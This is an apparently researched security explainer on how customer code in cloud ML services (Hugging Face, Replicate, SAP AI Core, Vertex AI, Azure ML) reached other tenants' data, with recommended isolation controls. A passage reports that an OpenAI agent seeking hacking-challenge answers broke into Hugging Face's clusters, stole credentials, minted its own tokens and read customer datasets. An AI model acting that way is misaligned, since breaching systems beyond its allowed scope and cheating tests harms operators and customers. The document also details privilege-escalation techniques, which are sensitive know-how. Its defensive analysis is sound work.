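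The code ran in a pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together on one machine. The researchers could reach the cloud metadata service from the pod and get the machine's credentials. In Amazon's Kubernetes service, which Hugging Face used, a machine can use these credentials to identify itself to the cluster. The researchers could therefore act as the machine, list the cluster's pods and read stored secrets that gave access to other systems. Wiz describes this as a common insecure default in Amazon's service, so Hugging Face may never have chosen to give customers' models these permissions.

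Wiz also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' small applications. The customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container. Wiz found the running container well confined, so the researchers moved their code into the build step, which ran in a different environment. The build machine saved finished container images to an internal registry that also held other customers' images. Any build could download or overwrite all of them, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy.

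A training service can have the same gap if it installs libraries from a list the customer provides. Installing a Python package can run code, so the machine that prepares the job needs the same isolation as the machine that trains the model.

Wiz recommended blocking pods from the metadata service and requiring authentication even on internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes and began using Wiz's product to scan its cloud for similar mistakes.

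### Internal networks that trusted the job

Replicate, a service for running and fine-tuning models, lets customers upload whole containers, so code execution is part of the product. It had avoided the credential mistake. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers' pod held no Kubernetes credentials, and their container lacked the privileges to escape easily to the host machine.

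But the pod also contained one of Replicate's own containers, and containers in the same pod share a network connection. Replicate's container had logged in, over an unencrypted connection, to a queue that carried many customers' requests. The customer's container ran as root with permission to inspect and create raw network traffic. The researchers could therefore read the traffic between Replicate's container and the queue and insert their own commands, without learning the queue's password.

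Each request in Replicate's queue contained a customer's prompt and an address to notify when the answer was ready. To show that they could access another account's requests, Wiz's researchers used a request from a second account of their own. By changing the address, they received both the prompt and the answer, and they could alter the answer before it was returned. Replicate fixed the problem promptly after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and Wiz says that no customer data was compromised.

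Replicate could have blocked this attack by encrypting the connection, by moving its own container to a separate pod, or by withholding the raw network permissions. Separate queues for each customer would have limited the damage even if all three measures had failed.

SAP AI Core, the business-software company SAP's platform for training and running models, is the closest of the 2024 cases to a code-accepting training service. The researchers described a training job in a configuration file, and SAP ran it. Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that SAP restricted the job's network access by sending its traffic through a filtering proxy in the same pod. SAP also rejected jobs that asked to run as root.

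However, SAP accepted a job that asked to run under the proxy's own user number. The traffic rules exempted that user, so the job escaped the filter and could reach SAP's internal network. Wiz found several services there that trusted anyone who could connect:

- A logging server displayed the AWS keys for its storage, which held logs from customers' jobs.
- Six file shares contained customers' code and training datasets, in a folder for each customer.
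- A deployment server installed whatever software it received, which gave the researchers administrator rights over the whole cluster.

With administrator access, Wiz's researchers could read the credentials that customers had stored with SAP, including keys to the customers' own AWS and database accounts. They checked this by retrieving the keys from their own test account in plain text. An attacker could therefore have moved on to customers' systems outside SAP.

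SAP released its first fix on 16 February 2024, three weeks after the report. Wiz bypassed it 12 days later using two new flaws, and SAP finished fixing all the flaws on 15 May. Wiz argues that passwords on the internal services would have kept a minor incident from becoming a complete takeover. senyuuri's *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of a guide to testing cloud providers, adds that the filter was weak because it ran in the pod it was meant to restrict, where the customer could influence the settings.

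### Attacks inside one customer's project

Researchers have published several similar attacks on Google's Vertex AI, but most don't let one customer reach another's data. Vertex runs a customer's jobs in a "tenant project", which Google owns and dedicates to one customer's project. Most of the attacks let someone with a limited role in that project read everything else in it.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two attacks. In the first, the researchers had permission to create a custom training job and little else. The job ran under an identity that Google manages, called a service agent. By default, this agent could read and write all of the project's storage buckets and access every table in its data warehouse. The agent had far more access than an employee who could only start training jobs, though all of this data belonged to the same customer.

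The second attack began with a malicious model that a data scientist might download from a public site and deploy. The deployed model could read every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of tuned language models. Google's console greyed out the export button for tuned language models, but the files were in buckets that the malicious model's identity could read. Google has fixed both problems.

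senyuuri's guide presents the second attack as a way to take a competitor's model. Unit 42's account doesn't support that, because the models it describes all came from the researchers' own project.

In 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported the same weakness in Vertex's service for hosting AI agents. A deployed agent's default identity could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also download Google's private container images, as the ModeLeak job had done. Both attacks therefore crossed the tenant boundary in one respect, by reaching some of the provider's own systems. Google told the researchers that the identity can't alter production images, a change that would have put other customers at risk. Google also clarified its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions.

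Orca Security, a cloud security company, found a similar problem in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. The service kept its job scripts in the customer's storage account. Someone with only write access to that storage could change a script, and the next scheduled job would run it with the job's permissions. In one test, Orca used a default single sign-on setting to act as the machine's creator, who owned the whole Azure subscription. The researchers then made their own limited account an owner too.

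Microsoft considers this intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. It still changed the service so that scheduled jobs run a saved snapshot of the code, and it plans to turn off single sign-on by default in a later version. Microsoft's view is technically reasonable, since anyone who can change a program before it runs can control what it does. But a company that gave a contractor write access to a storage account probably didn't expect the contractor to be able to run code.

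### A bucket name that anyone could register

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a Vertex flaw that does cross between customers. It was in the Python library that developers use to send models to Vertex. If a developer didn't specify a storage bucket, the library built a name from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, but the library checked only whether a bucket with that name existed, not who owned it.

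An attacker could therefore create the bucket first, in their own account, and the victim's library would upload the model there. Hadad found that the attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it, and an automated program did so in about 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the code in the attacker's pickle file ran inside the deployment.

The attacker needed only the identifier, which is often public, of a project that had not yet used its default bucket in that region, so the attack could succeed without any mistake by the victim.

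After getting in, Hadad's code obtained the credentials of the deployment's Google-managed identity, which gave access to model files from the victim's other deployments and to the names of the victim's data tables. The identity has the same name as the one in the second ModeLeak attack. Either Google's fixes, made more than a year earlier, hadn't limited the identity to a single deployment's files, or Google had since widened its access again.

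Google received the report on 5 March 2026. On 31 March it released a version of the library that adds a random string to the bucket name, and on 15 April it released one that also checks who owns the bucket. The ownership check is the stronger fix because it works even if an attacker learns the name. Developers have to upgrade to version 1.148.0 or later to get both fixes, since the flawed code runs on their own computers.

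A data-only service could have the same flaw if its upload tool creates a bucket for the customer. The attacker would receive the dataset and could read it without running any code. They might also be able to change the examples before training.

### The real intrusions at Hugging Face

In spring 2024 Hugging Face found that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Spaces, and suspected that the intruder had read some of the passwords and keys customers stored there. It revoked the affected access tokens, told their owners and reported the incident to the authorities. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* notes that the company did not say how many people were affected. According to Dataconomy's *huggingface was hacked* (2024), Hugging Face planned to replace its older tokens with ones that had narrower permissions. There appears to be no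 public explanation of how the intruder got in.

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent got code running on a dataset worker, took control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that one stolen credential gave access to several clusters because it belonged to a shared connector, which had administrator rights on all of them through a configuration error. The agent also found a key for signing identity tokens, so it could issue valid tokens to itself.

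noze adds that Hugging Face blocked pods across the cluster from the metadata service only after this incident. Wiz had recommended the same control two years earlier. The earlier fix may have covered only the machines that served models.

According to the summary on Schneier on Security, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking challenges it was trying to solve. It also read records of search queries. The agent was looking for test answers, so the little it read is a poor measure of how much it could have reached. Hugging Face closed the two entry routes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what its clusters will run.

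### Does one pattern fit the cases?

One simple pattern may be that the service let customers run code by design, and their jobs then reached other customers' data through credentials, networks or storage names rather than through a flaw in the training framework.

| Case | How the outside code came to run | What it used to get further | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Inference API, 2024 | Normal loading of a pickle file | The machine's credentials | Secrets in a cluster shared by customers |
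| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Customer's build instructions | An open internal registry | Other customers' container images |
| Replicate, 2024 | Customer's container | A neighbour's connection to a shared queue | Other customers' prompts and answers |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Customer's training job | Internal services without passwords | Other customers' files and cloud keys |
| Vertex AI jobs, models and agents, 2024 and 2026 | Customer's job, model or agent | A Google-managed identity with broad permissions | The same customer's project, and some Google images |
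| Azure Machine Learning | A script changed in storage | The permissions of the job or its owner | The same customer's subscription |
| Vertex AI upload hijack, 2026 | A model replaced during upload | A Google-managed identity with broad permissions | Another customer's project |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Flaws in dataset processing | Machine and cluster credentials | Internal clusters and five datasets |

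The first five rows fit well. Loading a pickle file differs slightly from running a customer's script, but Hugging Face knew that such files could run code and chose to support them. No attack in the table used a memory-corruption bug in PyTorch or another framework.

The July 2026 intrusion fits this pattern only after the agent got in. Hugging Face hadn't meant a dataset to run code on its workers, and the agent had to exploit flaws in the company's pipeline to make one do so. The upload hijack also fits poorly, because the way in was the storage name, and Google never intended to let one customer run code in another's deployment.

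A flaw in the notebooks of Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, let anyone who had another customer's workspace identifier read and change that customer's notebook without submitting a job. senyuuri reports that the service required no login and that Microsoft had never treated the identifier as secret. Microsoft fixed the flaw in two days by requiring an access token.

Some later flaws in Azure Machine Learning can't be classified because their public records are too short. GCVE's *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) describes one from July 2025 as improper authorization, with no known exploitation. stack.watch's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning* lists another from the same day, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, and two notebook flaws from May 2026. In the standard scoring system, only a flaw that affects something beyond the vulnerable component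 can score above 9.8. That could be another customer's data or just another part of the same customer's account.

The pattern also depends on which services researchers choose to examine. Researchers can run their own code from the start on a service that accepts it, but on a data-only service they must first find a bug in software they can't see. The absence of framework flaws from these cases is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are harmless on data-only services.

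Successful attacks are also more likely to be published. Wiz examined several AI services for its 2024 project but did not report how many withstood its attacks. Wiz, Orca and Palo Alto Networks, the company behind Unit 42, all sell products that look for these weaknesses. But the providers confirmed and fixed most of the findings, so the individual cases are reliable.

### Controls that must sit outside the job

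In most of these cases the service is meant to run customers' code, so a provider can't detect an attack just by noticing that unfamiliar code has run, and has to limit what the code can reach.

Blocking the metadata service would have closed the route that Wiz used at Hugging Face. On AWS, operators can limit how many network steps the service's reply may travel. A pod is normally one step further than the machine it runs on, so a limit of one lets the machine get its credentials but stops most pods. The limit doesn't stop pods that share the machine's network connection, so a provider should also block the metadata address in its network rules.

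Some jobs need an identity, for instance to read a training file from storage, but a narrow role like the one Bedrock uses is enough for that. Google advises customers to bring their own identity, which leaves them to define one, and many will keep the default. A narrow default would protect those customers too, though their jobs might fail until somebody grants the missing permission.

Registries, queues and file shares need to authenticate requests, even on an internal network. A build machine should have write access only to its own customer's part of the registry and read-only access to the provider's standard images. If customers' requests share a queue, the program beside a customer's container should hold a credential that gives access only to that customer's entries. Code that uploads to a storage bucket should verify the bucket's owner every time, because somebody else may have registered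 the name.

A provider should also block outbound traffic by default and enforce the block from outside the pod. SAP's filter failed because the job could take on the identity of the program enforcing it. Rules on the host machine or the network are much harder for a job to change, unless the job can take over the host. They also make it harder to send out stolen data, such as the credentials that the malicious model sent to an outside address in the upload hijack.

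Short-lived credentials aren't enough if an intruder can issue new ones, as the agent in the July 2026 intrusion could with the signing key. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping signing keys in a separate service that issues tokens without revealing the keys.

### SageMaker's network isolation setting

SageMaker offers several of these controls in one setting. By default, its training containers can connect to the internet. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), a guide for its European Sovereign Cloud, warns that malicious code, such as code in a public library the customer installed by accident, could use this connection to send the customer's data elsewhere.

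A customer who turns on network isolation removes that connection. The container can't make outbound calls to any service, including Amazon's storage, and it receives no AWS credentials. SageMaker uses the customer's role outside the container to copy the training data in and the finished model out. If a job runs on several machines, their containers can still communicate with each other.

As on Bedrock, customers can also connect a job to their own private network. This is more flexible, but AWS warns that customers may configure it incorrectly. If they combine it with isolation, SageMaker does its copying through the private network and the container still has no network access. AWS requires isolation for anything from its Marketplace, where customers run another company's software on their own data.

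Isolation breaks jobs that need a network. A script can't install packages when it starts, download a base model from the Hugging Face Hub or send training charts to an outside service. The customer has to build the libraries into the container and supply the model as an input. Scripts that read data directly from storage during training also fail, so the customer has to have SageMaker copy the data in first. Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt because the job can't reach a grader on another machine. AWS's ready-made containers for reinforcement learning and for Chainer, a deep-learning framework, don't support isolation because they need access to storage.

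On Vertex, an equivalent setting would have left the ModeLeak training job with no credentials to steal. The upload hijack could still have replaced the model, and the replacement could have returned wrong answers, but its malicious code would have had no credentials to collect and no way to send anything out. Isolation also doesn't stop a malicious library from reading the job's own dataset or tampering with the model the job is training.

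The isolation setting protects honest customers from code they didn't mean to trust. AWS can't rely on it to keep customers apart, because it is optional and a malicious customer would leave it off. When isolation is off, the credentials in the container should be those of the customer's own role, which give a malicious customer no new access. If an honest customer leaves it off, untrusted code in the container could do anything that role permits.
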